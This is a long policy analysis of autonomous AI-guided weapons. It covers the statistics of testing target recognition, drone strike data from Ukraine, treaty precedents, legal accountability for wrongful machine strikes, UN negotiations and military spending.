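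The enemy changes conditions on purpose. CSIS found that Russian and Ukrainian forces both use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, although it also says well-maintained AI can identify some of these decoys. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* explains that a stricter test cannot by itself constrain an adversary who acts after the test ends. An enemy who captures a drone can try one paint pattern after another until the software fails. That pattern might never appear in 2,995 random trials, but the enemy could have it on every truck at the front within a month.

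Deception often only wastes the attacker's munitions. But it endangers civilians when the enemy puts an inflatable tank in a village, or when its soldiers start using ordinary vans and the attacker widens the target profile to include such vans.

Finally, errors cluster. Suppose testers use 3,000 images, 30 from each of 100 scenes. If the software misreads a tractor in one image, it will probably misread the same tractor in other images of that scene. If errors in the same scene have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample by 15.5, leaving the equivalent of about 190 independent trials, which is too few to rule out an error rate as high as 1 per cent.

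The same dependence makes failures in use more dangerous. If 10,000 drones each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, about ten wrong strikes will happen, in different places and for different reasons. But if the drones share a fault triggered by one model of ambulance, the average error rate may look the same for months, until a battle takes place near a hospital that uses that model. Agreement within a swarm offers little protection, because twenty drones with the same software and the same view of a bus are likely to make the same mistake.

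### What drone strikes in Ukraine have shown

The war in Ukraine has produced more combat data on AI-guided drones than any earlier war, but almost all the public figures are hit rates, meaning the share of drones that strike what they were aimed at. A hit rate doesn't show how often the object was what the attacker believed it to be, let alone how often it was a lawful target.

The best-known figure comes from the CSIS report, which Breaking Defense covered in March 2025. It found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so one or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. The report drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. The improvement is in flying, since a human pilot finds and confirms the target and the software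 then flies the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the radio link. The drones were expected only to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and often could not hit a tank's weakest point.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually controlled drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time. CSIS heard a similar range for highly skilled pilots. A rise from 40 to 75 per cent would nearly double the hit rate. That is still valuable to an army, but much less than the threefold or fourfold gain that CSIS reported.

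According to DroneXL (2026), a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a small attack drone from a company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, advertises a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent. This rate is close to the CSIS figure, but the pamphlet is not independent evidence.

The reports on the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, are much worse and harder to interpret. Militarnyi's *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* relays the newspaper Welt's account of a Ukrainian document in which the drone hit its target in 5 of 14 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 13 and 65 per cent. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the drones had trouble taking off. According to the Kyiv Post, a German presentation from November 2025 stated that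 only 25 per cent launched in front-line tests. The presentation also listed the AI components for guidance and target acquisition as missing, so these results are probably not evidence about AI guidance. Helsing disputed the reports and told DW in January 2026 that the first test results were "encouraging".

There appears to be no public figure for how often AI-guided drones in Ukraine strike the wrong kind of object. Producing one would be hard because someone would have to find out what each drone hit, often behind enemy lines. A New York Times report reposted by the AI Incident Database describes a Bumblebee drone that held its course towards a building on its own and exploded against an outside wall. The hit made the position untenable, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers.

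Recognising a type of object is only part of identifying a lawful target. ZIR, a Ukrainian module described by CSIS, can sort objects into infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and other classes. Even if it classified every minivan correctly, it could not determine which ones were carrying troops. Under the procedure CSIS describes, the pilot makes that judgement.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises New York Times findings that, until recently, both Russia and Ukraine used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. This has begun to change. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, AI on the country's long-range drones now identifies military equipment in the final phase of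 flight. But many drones described as autonomous are much simpler. In September 2026, a Russian security source quoted by Janes said that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia follow pre-programmed routes.

The first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone that selected its own final target occurred in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was to choose what to hit. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to contact an operator. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), this one failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three people.

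A single success rate would not show what went wrong. The software may have recognised the propane tanks perfectly, in which case the failure was in how the drone flew. But recognising a propane tank does not establish that a petrol station is a lawful target, and no improvement in the software would have settled that. The account relies on Ukrainian investigators. Meduza notes that the New York Times photographed modules from two other drones but did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

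A military can also tolerate errors that civilians cannot. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's study of Russian weapons, published as AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* in November 2026, argues that large numbers of cheap drones would cancel out even a 25 per cent algorithmic error. A commander with 1,000 drones may accept 250 failures, but if each failure is a strike on something else, each could kill a bystander. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. It costs a few hundred dollars, far less than a test programme with thousands of trials.

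### As good as a trained soldier

Arkin's standard is that a robot should follow the law better than soldiers do. To apply it, testers would need to know how often soldiers make mistakes. They could show a trained crew and the software the same vehicles under the same time limits. If the crew misread 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and the software 1 per cent, testers would need to show each of them about 2,300 vehicles to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Armies could do this, but a laboratory comparison would leave out soldiers' fear and fatigue, which are a large part of the argument for machines. It would also leave out soldiers' ability to ask a colleague or wait.

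A larger problem is that a machine examines far more objects than a human crew does. A crew that checks 50 vehicles in an hour and misreads 2 per cent of them makes one mistake, while a swarm with the same error rate that checks 10,000 makes 200. The swarm would meet a standard of "as good as a trained soldier" on every vehicle even though it does 200 times as much harm. A fair comparison would have to count wrong strikes per lawful target destroyed or per mission.

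### A fixed error rate

A numerical standard such as 0.1 per cent is the same for everyone, and a weapon either meets it or does not. It also removes the need to find a representative soldier.

The difficulty is deciding which error rate to use. In the example with 10,000 objects, errors occurred in 1 per cent of non-target objects, 1.04 per cent of all objects and 51 per cent of strikes. A manufacturer would prefer the first two rates. The rate per strike is more informative for civilians, but it changes with the surroundings, so no laboratory can certify it once and for all.

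A single rate also counts all errors equally. Striking a tank that has already been destroyed wastes a munition, while striking a bus may kill forty people. Missing a lawful target is also an error, and engineers can usually reduce mistaken strikes by accepting more missed targets, or the reverse. Raising the confidence threshold for a strike, for example, will spare more buses but let more launchers escape. A sensible standard would therefore set separate limits for different errors, with the strictest for confusing protected people and vehicles with military ones.

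One risk of a numerical standard is that a commander whose munition has passed with an error rate of 0.1 per cent might feel entitled to launch it anywhere, although the law still requires feasible precautions in each attack. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt is enough. A published error rate could help people apply that rule but could not replace it.

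### Limits on place and target

The ICRC's approach largely avoids the question of how good the software is by limiting where the weapon may go and what it may attack. The base-rate example shows why this works. The expected number of wrong strikes is roughly

other objects in the area × chance of misreading each one

Over the whole district, the expected number of wrong strikes was 9,900 × 1 per cent, or 99. If the commander confines the same munitions to a closed military zone with 100 lawful targets and only 100 other objects, they still strike 95 targets, but the expected number of wrong strikes falls to one. To get the same result over the whole district by improving the software alone, engineers would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 10,000.

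Limits on targets reduce the second factor, because few things at sea resemble a warship. Limiting the number of strikes also helps. Munitions limited to six strikes can make at most six wrong ones, however badly the software fails, even if an enemy has found a paint pattern that fools every drone.

However, the calculation holds only if someone knows what is in the area throughout the mission. The software must still be reliable when the weapon is confined to a closed zone, because a single wrong strike could hit the only ambulance there.

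The most defensible standard would combine tests with limits. Testers would measure how often a particular version of the software misidentifies particular kinds of object under specified conditions. The commander would multiply that rate by the number of such objects likely to be in the area during the mission to get the expected number of wrong strikes, and could launch only if the result was below a set maximum. Choosing that maximum would still be a moral and political decision that testing can't settle. But the commander would know to estimate the number of such objects before launching, and a reviewer could check the calculation afterwards.

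### Numbers in existing weapons treaties

States have already agreed on numerical and technical conditions for other weapons.

| Treaty | Weapon | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Unanchored contact mines at sea | Must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them |
| CCW Amended Protocol II (1996) | Anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery | No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days; no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days |
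| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Weapons with explosive submunitions | Exempt from the ban only if they contain fewer than ten; each must weigh more than 4 kg, detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation |

The rule for scattered mines relies on two mechanisms. The first blows the mine up. If it fails, a backup disables the mine, for instance when a battery that the fuse needs runs down. If the first fails in 10 per cent of mines and the second in 1 per cent of those, one mine in 1,000 remains dangerous. This works only if the two failures are independent. A storage fault that ruined both mechanisms would undermine the safeguard, much as a shared software fault undermines a swarm.

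The protocol does not say how many mines a state must test or how confident it must be in the result. By the earlier calculation, a state would have to test 2,995 mines without a failure to establish the one-in-1,000 rate directly. States could also delay compliance for older stocks by up to nine years. Even so, the protocol gives designers a definite figure to aim for, and other governments can cite it.

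Some governments negotiating the cluster munitions treaty wanted to exempt weapons with a low enough failure rate, but the final text contains no such rate and lists physical features instead. Combat experience had made failure rates look untrustworthy. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern showed in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that a self-destructing submunition with an advertised failure rate of about 1 per cent or less had failed close to 10 per cent of the time in Lebanon.

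In 2008 the United States adopted a national policy that after 2018 its forces would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. In November 2017, with few weapons that met the standard, the Pentagon dropped the deadline because it regarded the older munitions as militarily necessary. A ministry can abandon its own limit just as it becomes restrictive, which is an argument for putting numerical limits in a treaty.

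These conditions cover timers, batteries, weight and the number of submunitions, which engineers can test without knowing much about the battlefield. None of them limits how often a weapon may misidentify what it attacks, so they are better precedents for the ICRC's limits on time, area and number of strikes than for a maximum rate of misidentification. According to Meduza, some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. The conditions would help directly with that problem, because a treaty could require autonomous munitions to disable themselves as dependably as scattered mines must.

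### What a legal review can demand

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, doesn't prescribe any particular evidence, so reviewers can ask for whatever they need. For an autonomous munition, useful evidence would include:

- a precise statement of the task, the permitted targets and the conditions of use;
- counts of each type of error, with the number of trials behind them and the resulting margin of uncertainty;
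- proof that the engineers did not train the software on the test images;
- results against decoys, jamming and a team of testers who try to fool the weapon;
- the exact software version tested, and a list of changes that would require a new review;
- records of every failed test and of what the weapon does when it is unsure.

With this evidence, a reviewer could approve the munition for some settings and not others. For example, if its software confused tanks with tractors but almost never misidentified a warship, the reviewer could approve the munition for use at sea and forbid it on farmland.

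In September 2026, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted tests to include "realistic" simulations, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine said these should reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough. That is reasonable for a radar-homing munition with a long service record, but it would be a poor reason not to simulate a town that no test range can reproduce.

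The delegates also discussed updates, and Britain proposed a new review whenever a modification has a "material impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. If engineers retrain the software every week, the proposal's effect would depend largely on who decides what is material. A practical rule would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, along with some new examples, and send the weapon back for legal review if any important error rate rose.

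Ukraine, which is fighting a major war with these technologies, supported keeping predictability and reliability in the text. Its delegate called the wording "ordinary common sense", since any responsible commander wants a weapon that works as expected. According to the United Nations transcript, the draft of 3 September still contained both terms along with traceability, although Chile regretted that explainability no longer had equal status. The group deleted the terms the next day.

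### Why no state has published a threshold

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have published a maximum rate at which its autonomous weapons may misidentify targets. Governments have not explained why in detail, but there are several likely reasons.

The best argument against setting a numerical reliability threshold is that one number would not fit every use. An error rate that is safe in the open ocean could be disastrous in a city. This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but not against separate thresholds for particular weapons and settings.

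Militaries also have a reason to keep test results secret, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which a munition fails could create them. But a defence ministry could publish the standard its weapons must meet without publishing their test results, just as the mine protocol sets a failure rate without describing any country's fuses.

The political risk may matter more. A minister who announced that one strike in 200 may hit the wrong object would seem to be approving civilian deaths in advance, and lawyers could quote the figure after every accident. The errors happen whether or not a government publishes a figure, but it is much harder to show that the government accepted them if it never published one.

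Governments also want to remain free to decide how reliable a weapon must be. The American directive's "acceptable levels" of failure can change with military need. Israel denies that reliability is a legal requirement, so it has no legal reason to define it.

A government that will not publish a weapon's error rate could still publish its testing method: what it counts as an error, how many trials and what confidence level it requires, and whether anyone other than the manufacturer runs the tests. This would give an enemy little help but let other states judge whether a promise of rigorous testing means 30 trials or 3,000.

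## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a machine

Some autonomous weapons will strike the wrong target however strict the tests are. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend twenty minutes searching six kilometres of road for rocket launchers. The drone has passed its legal review, scouts saw launchers on the road that morning, and the commander has looked for civilian traffic and found none. An ambulance with a red cross on each side and a stretcher rack on its roof then turns onto the road. The software misidentifies the rack as launch tubes, and the drone dives and kills the driver, a nurse and a patient.

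A soldier who knowingly shot at this ambulance would be a war criminal, but nobody on the commander's side knew it was there. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine has caused a wrongful death and it seems unfair to hold any person responsible.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known account of the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

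1. People can fight a war justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. It is unfair to hold programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible for those choices.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Using autonomous weapons in war is therefore wrong.

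Sparrow accepted that negligent programmers are to blame. If the drone's makers never showed its software a picture of an ambulance, they should answer for the result. But if they tested it on thousands of ambulances and told the army that it misreads one in a thousand, the army should answer for choosing to take that risk. Sparrow also argued that a learning machine will do things its makers could not predict, and compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

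An artillery commander is responsible for stray shells because the commander chose to fire a weapon that sometimes misses. Sparrow thought commanders could be responsible for robots in the same way, but only while the robots behave like ordinary weapons. As a machine chooses more of its own targets, the commander's orders do less to determine whom it kills.

Sparrow argued that the machine cannot be held responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and only something that can suffer can be punished. The army could scrap the machine, but that would not punish it. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are not responsible enough to deserve punishment.

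The premise about commanders is weak for present weapons. People built the target profile that the drone on the road applies, and the commander set where and for how long the drone would apply it, so the commander is much more like an artillery officer than an officer in charge of children. The artillery comparison is less convincing if the software is so opaque that nobody could have foreseen the confusion over the stretcher rack.

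The first premise is also ambiguous. If it means only that someone must explain the deaths, apologise and correct the fault, there is no responsibility gap, because the commander can do all of that without being guilty of anything. If it means that someone must deserve punishment, the argument also applies to ordinary weapons, because a bomb with a broken fin can kill people without anyone being at fault.

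### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal law does require a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against medical vehicles that properly display the red cross. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty.

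| What the commander knew or did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Wanted the drone to hit ambulances | War crime |
| Was virtually certain that it would hit one | Probably a war crime |
| Knew of a serious risk and launched anyway | Disputed |
| Should have known of the risk but did not | No war crime as the direct attacker; possibly a military offence |
| Made every reasonable check | No crime |

The dispute is over recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Additional Protocol I treats "wilfully" attacking civilians as a grave breach, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Galić* judgment of 2003 that "wilfully" includes recklessness. ICC judges have held that Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not cover recklessness. A commander who knew that the drone often confused ambulances with launchers might therefore be guilty under the *Galić*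 standard but not under the Rome Statute. National courts can apply their own definitions, which matters because the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the Statute.

A prosecutor might try to prove near-certainty across a whole campaign. If each flight has a one-in-500 chance of striking an ambulance, 1,000 flights have about an 86 per cent chance of striking at least one, and 3,000 have more than a 99 per cent chance. A general who ordered 3,000 flights and knew the rate could be almost sure of killing an ambulance crew. But courts usually ask what the accused knew about a particular attack, and the same reasoning could make any general who ordered enough artillery fire a criminal.

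Programmers are even harder to convict of war crimes, since they may have finished their work years before the war and had no particular attack in mind. If a manager hid tests showing that the software confused ambulances with launchers, prosecutors would have a better chance under national laws on fraud or manslaughter.

### What "should have known" covers

Command responsibility has a lower standard, negligence, but it applies only when a commander's forces have committed a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they knew "or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The drone cannot commit a crime, because it has no intentions, and the people who launched it did not commit one either, so the commander had no crime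 to prevent or punish.

Some lawyers have suggested applying the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous weapons as if they were subordinates. That would extend the doctrine considerably, since a commander cannot discipline a weapon or report it to a prosecutor.

The doctrine still covers some important cases. If a junior officer deliberately uses the drone to attack ambulances, a superior who should have noticed can be guilty too. The commander's own legal position also changes after the first accident, because someone who hears that the drone mistook a stretcher rack for launch tubes and sends the same version down the same road the next day is knowingly taking a serious risk. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest for the first error of its kind, provided that reports of errors reach the people who order the next flight.

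### Whether the gap is any wider than for other weapons

People have also attacked hospitals by mistake without going to prison. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military found that the crew had confused it with a building held by the Taliban. It disciplined 16 people but decided that the attack was not a war crime, because none of them knew they were striking a hospital.

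This is good evidence that criminal law leaves a similar gap for weapons that people aim. But investigators at Kunduz could ask what each person saw, believed and failed to check, and the military could punish specific failings. By contrast, nobody looked at the ambulance before the drone struck it. Autonomy may not reduce war crimes convictions much, but it removes some of the decisions for which an army could discipline someone.

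Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a different reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They compared weapons to bridges, for which societies set a tolerable risk of failure. An engineer who builds below that standard is to blame, as is an official who sets it too low. If a sound bridge collapses in a freak storm, nobody is to blame, and this doesn't reveal a flaw in the system of responsibility. Likewise, there may be nobody to blame for the strike on the ambulance if the drone met a justified standard and the commander used it properly.

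This is the most convincing answer to Sparrow, but it depends on a standard that people can identify and challenge. No state appears to have published one for misidentified targets. Without one, an army can afterwards describe any accident as within tolerance.

### Giving commanders the duty

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does and to accept any punishment. Victims' families would then know whom to blame, and that person would have a strong reason to be cautious because their career would be at risk.

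Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, so a fair court could not convict on that basis. The punishment may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for a complex system's failure lands on the nearest human. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been inattentive, but had not designed the software or decided to test it on public roads.

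A better version would give commanders duties they can perform and punish them for neglecting those duties. It could require the commander on the road to consult a current list of hospitals, record why the area seemed clear, and ground the drone after any suspected error. US military law already punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the commander intended to hit an ambulance. A commander who performed every duty would go unpunished, which is fair, but the ambulance crew's families could still hold only the state responsible.

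### The responsibility of the state

A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. The GGE on LAWS affirmed in its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) that this principle covers wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons. A claimant does not have to identify a guilty officer, so state responsibility avoids most of Sparrow's problem.

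State responsibility requires a breach of the law, and the ambulance strike may not be one. Some lawyers hold that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not violated the duty to spare protected vehicles. Others think the mistake excuses the individual but not the state. On the first view, the families would have no legal claim against anyone, because the commander's careful checks would make the mistake reasonable.

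Even families with a valid claim have few places to bring it. Foreign courts generally give states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, and American law bars claims arising from combat in wartime. Governments sometimes pay voluntarily, but the amounts vary widely. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian wage earner killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and $150,000 for each of the other Iranian victims. After the Kunduz hospital strike, it paid about $6,000 for each death.

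### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a more dependable system in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), in which states would pay for serious violations of the law of war caused by their autonomous weapons, without proof that any person was at fault. A tort is a wrong for which the person who caused it owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including in lawful attacks.

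Under the later proposal, the families would have to show that the drone belonged to a particular state and that it killed their relatives, but not that the commander had been careless or that the attack was illegal. People who had done something worse could still face criminal trials.

The payments would also give states a reason to improve their weapons. Suppose one flight in 500 kills three civilians and the state owes $500,000 for each. It would owe an average of $3,000 per flight. Halving the error rate would save $15 million over 10,000 flights, which would pay for a good deal of testing.

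One objection is that a rich state might treat compensation as a fee for killing people. Keeping criminal penalties for intentional attacks partly answers this, but a government could still prefer paying to restraining its forces. Another objection is that the states most likely to owe money have little reason to join. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects offers a precedent, since it makes states liable without fault for harm on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. But falling satellites rarely hit anyone, so liability for them costs states much less than liability for civilian deaths in war would.

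Compensation does not meet Sparrow's requirement that a person be held to blame, but it would help the families more than a search for a guilty person who may not exist.

### The responsibility clauses in the UN text

The UN group spent much of its final session on the clauses about responsibility. The table compares its December 2025 draft with the debate in the last week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Debate in the final week |
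|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | States, parties to a conflict and individuals, because responsibility cannot pass to machines | Russia wanted both "responsible" and "accountable"; the United States asked for time to consider what "accountable" meant |
| Human chain of command | States "must ensure" individual accountability, including through such a chain | Türkiye wanted "should ensure" |
| Interfaces, instructions and training | States "should provide" interfaces and instructions that users understand, and train them | Russia and India preferred "are encouraged to"; Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden wanted to keep "should" |
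| Incidents | States "must ensure" effective internal mechanisms for investigation, reporting and action | The chair removed those three purposes; the verb remained in dispute |

The human chain of command would at least show who ordered the drone onto the road. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that chains of command must always be human, and that real accountability requires meaningful human control. That is a fair point about individuals, but it goes too far for states, which can pay compensation for harm that no person controlled. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 likewise stressed the role of humans in ensuring responsibility.

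Training and interfaces affect what a commander can fairly be expected to know. If instructors had warned that roof racks confuse the software, the commander would have no excuse for overlooking the risk. The United States suggested moving the measure on automation bias into this part of the text, since the measure concerns the people who use the weapon.

Türkiye objected to "must ensure" because, it said, the law has not settled which individual bears criminal responsibility when no human intervenes in the choice of target. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair replied that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability. Pakistan had already argued that individual accountability and effective investigation are impossible without traceability and explainability. By the end of the week, the group had deleted all four terms from the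 draft.

Russia objected that the clause on incidents interfered in states' internal affairs, and the United States said it presented good practice as a legal obligation. Pakistan answered that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that the draft let each state design its own procedure. Pakistan had the better argument on serious violations, but the clause also covered incidents that only "may involve" a violation, and it is less clear that the law requires states to investigate all of those.

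On 3 September the chair presented a shorter version of the clause. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it contained only what was essential "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That afternoon Britain pointed out that the clause no longer explained what the mechanisms were for, and suggested adding "addressing incidents". On how strongly to word the obligation, the United States, Britain and South Korea favoured "need to", Russia "are encouraged to" and Panama "must", according to the transcript. The chair had also limited the clause to a state's own use of autonomous weapons, so it gave the ambulance's home country no part in the inquiry.

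The chair told the preparatory meeting a week later that the adopted report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript. But the report does not require weapons to be traceable, so a state could set up an office to handle incidents and give it nothing to examine. The clauses are also not yet binding, and Türkiye put on record that it understood "must" to reflect only obligations a state already has.

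### What records an investigation would need

At the session on 3 September, a representative of Nottingham University defined traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". Israel had complained that the standard the word sets was unclear. Listing the required records would address that complaint better than adding another adjective. In the ambulance case, investigators would need the following.

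| What they have to establish | Records |
|---|---|
| Who ordered the flight and what they knew | Mission order, intelligence reports, list of hospitals and ambulance routes |
| What the drone was set to attack | Target profile, search area, time limit, confidence required for a strike |
| Whether the drone was fit for the task | Software version, legal review and its conditions, test results for ambulances, earlier incident reports |
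| What the software detected | Time-stamped images, with each label and confidence score |
| Whether anyone could have stopped the strike | State of the radio link, operator's display, every command sent |

Data of this kind can show how a machine's software contributed to a death. After the Uber crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to establish that its software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never identified her as a pedestrian. Without those records, investigators might have looked only at the inattentive driver.

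A drone that explodes on impact destroys any unprotected data on board. It could send a short record before it dives. Ten still images of 100 kilobytes each total one megabyte and take about eight seconds to send at one megabit per second. Jamming may block even that, so the drone would also need a protected memory chip, encrypted in case the enemy finds it first. The mission order and software version can be kept at the base.

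The log might show that the software identified a launcher with 97 per cent confidence, but not why. Investigators who have the images and the exact software version could, for example, edit out the stretcher rack and run the software again. If the label changes to "ambulance", they have found the likely cause of the error, even if nobody can explain the network's internal workings.

Prosecutors can examine a weapon's source code and training data only if the army and its supplier let them. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the report's adoption that nothing in it should require states to share either. Keeping this material from rivals is reasonable, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from a state's own prosecutors. An army could deposit a sealed copy of each software version with an inspector outside the chain of command, so that the unit under investigation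 does not control the evidence. The recording rule in the US Senate's draft defence bill would at least give the inspector records to examine.

### Inquiries so far

After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet in 2003, a British inquiry showed how much investigators can learn when the weapon survives. But the inquiry examined causes and was not a criminal trial.

A UN panel had much less evidence about drone attacks in Libya. In 2021 the panel, which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, reported that forces allied with the government had used Kargu-2 drones and other loitering munitions against retreating fighters in 2020. It described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether a drone had selected a target by itself or killed anyone, and the Turkish manufacturer said that an operator has to authorise attacks.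 A mission log could have shown whether an operator authorised these attacks.

The officers who described Lavender said that people approved each strike in Gaza, so prosecutors would have individuals to question. The central legal issues would be whether approving a target after 20 seconds was reckless and whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister in November 2024. Its published summary of the allegations covers starvation and attacks on civilians but does not mention software that selects targets.

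If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, humans sent it to a petrol station and left its software to select what to hit there. If the station was a civilian object and the people who sent the drone knew that, they themselves directed an attack at a civilian object, and a prosecutor would not need to know why the software selected a particular propane tank. Ukraine joined the ICC in January 2025, so the court could in principle try them even though Russia is not a member.

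## Whether competition makes restraint impossible

Careful testing, human supervision and record-keeping take time and money, and governments worry that their rivals will skip them. According to Lawfare, Hegseth has said military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. If he is right, a government that holds back mainly helps its enemies.

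### Whether military AI is an arms race

Political scientists usually define "arms race" more narrowly than other people, who often use the term for any military rivalry. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25 per cent.

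Figures from SIPRI (2026) allow a rough test. The last column gives the average yearly growth implied by its totals for 2016 and 2025.

| Country | Military spending in 2025 | Real change from 2024 | Average real change per year since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | 1.2% |
| China | $336 billion (estimate) | +7.4% | 5.5% |
| Russia | $190 billion (estimate) | +5.9% | 7.8% |
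| Ukraine | $84 billion (estimate) | +20% | 36% |

By this test, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025. Chinese spending grew unusually fast but by less than 10 per cent, and American spending fell, mainly because there was no new supplementary money for military aid to Ukraine. Ukraine's spending growth was above the threshold, but it would be spending heavily even without AI because it is fighting an invasion.

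The American figure could soon change, because the total defence request for 2027 is 42 per cent larger than the 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Even if Congress approved the full request, Chinese spending would also have to grow faster to meet Wallace's definition.

A race in one kind of weapon may not show up in total spending, however, because a defence ministry can pay for drones by buying fewer jets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon might do this if Congress refused extra money (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

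Scharre doubted that there was a race even in this narrower sense. He cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition", which depends on how well each military learns to use the technology. It is also hard to say who is ahead. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that progress can be measured in so many ways that a careful selection of measures can support any story.

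### What the main military powers are building

The United States has planned the largest increase. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and had repeated test failures. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). That group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much.

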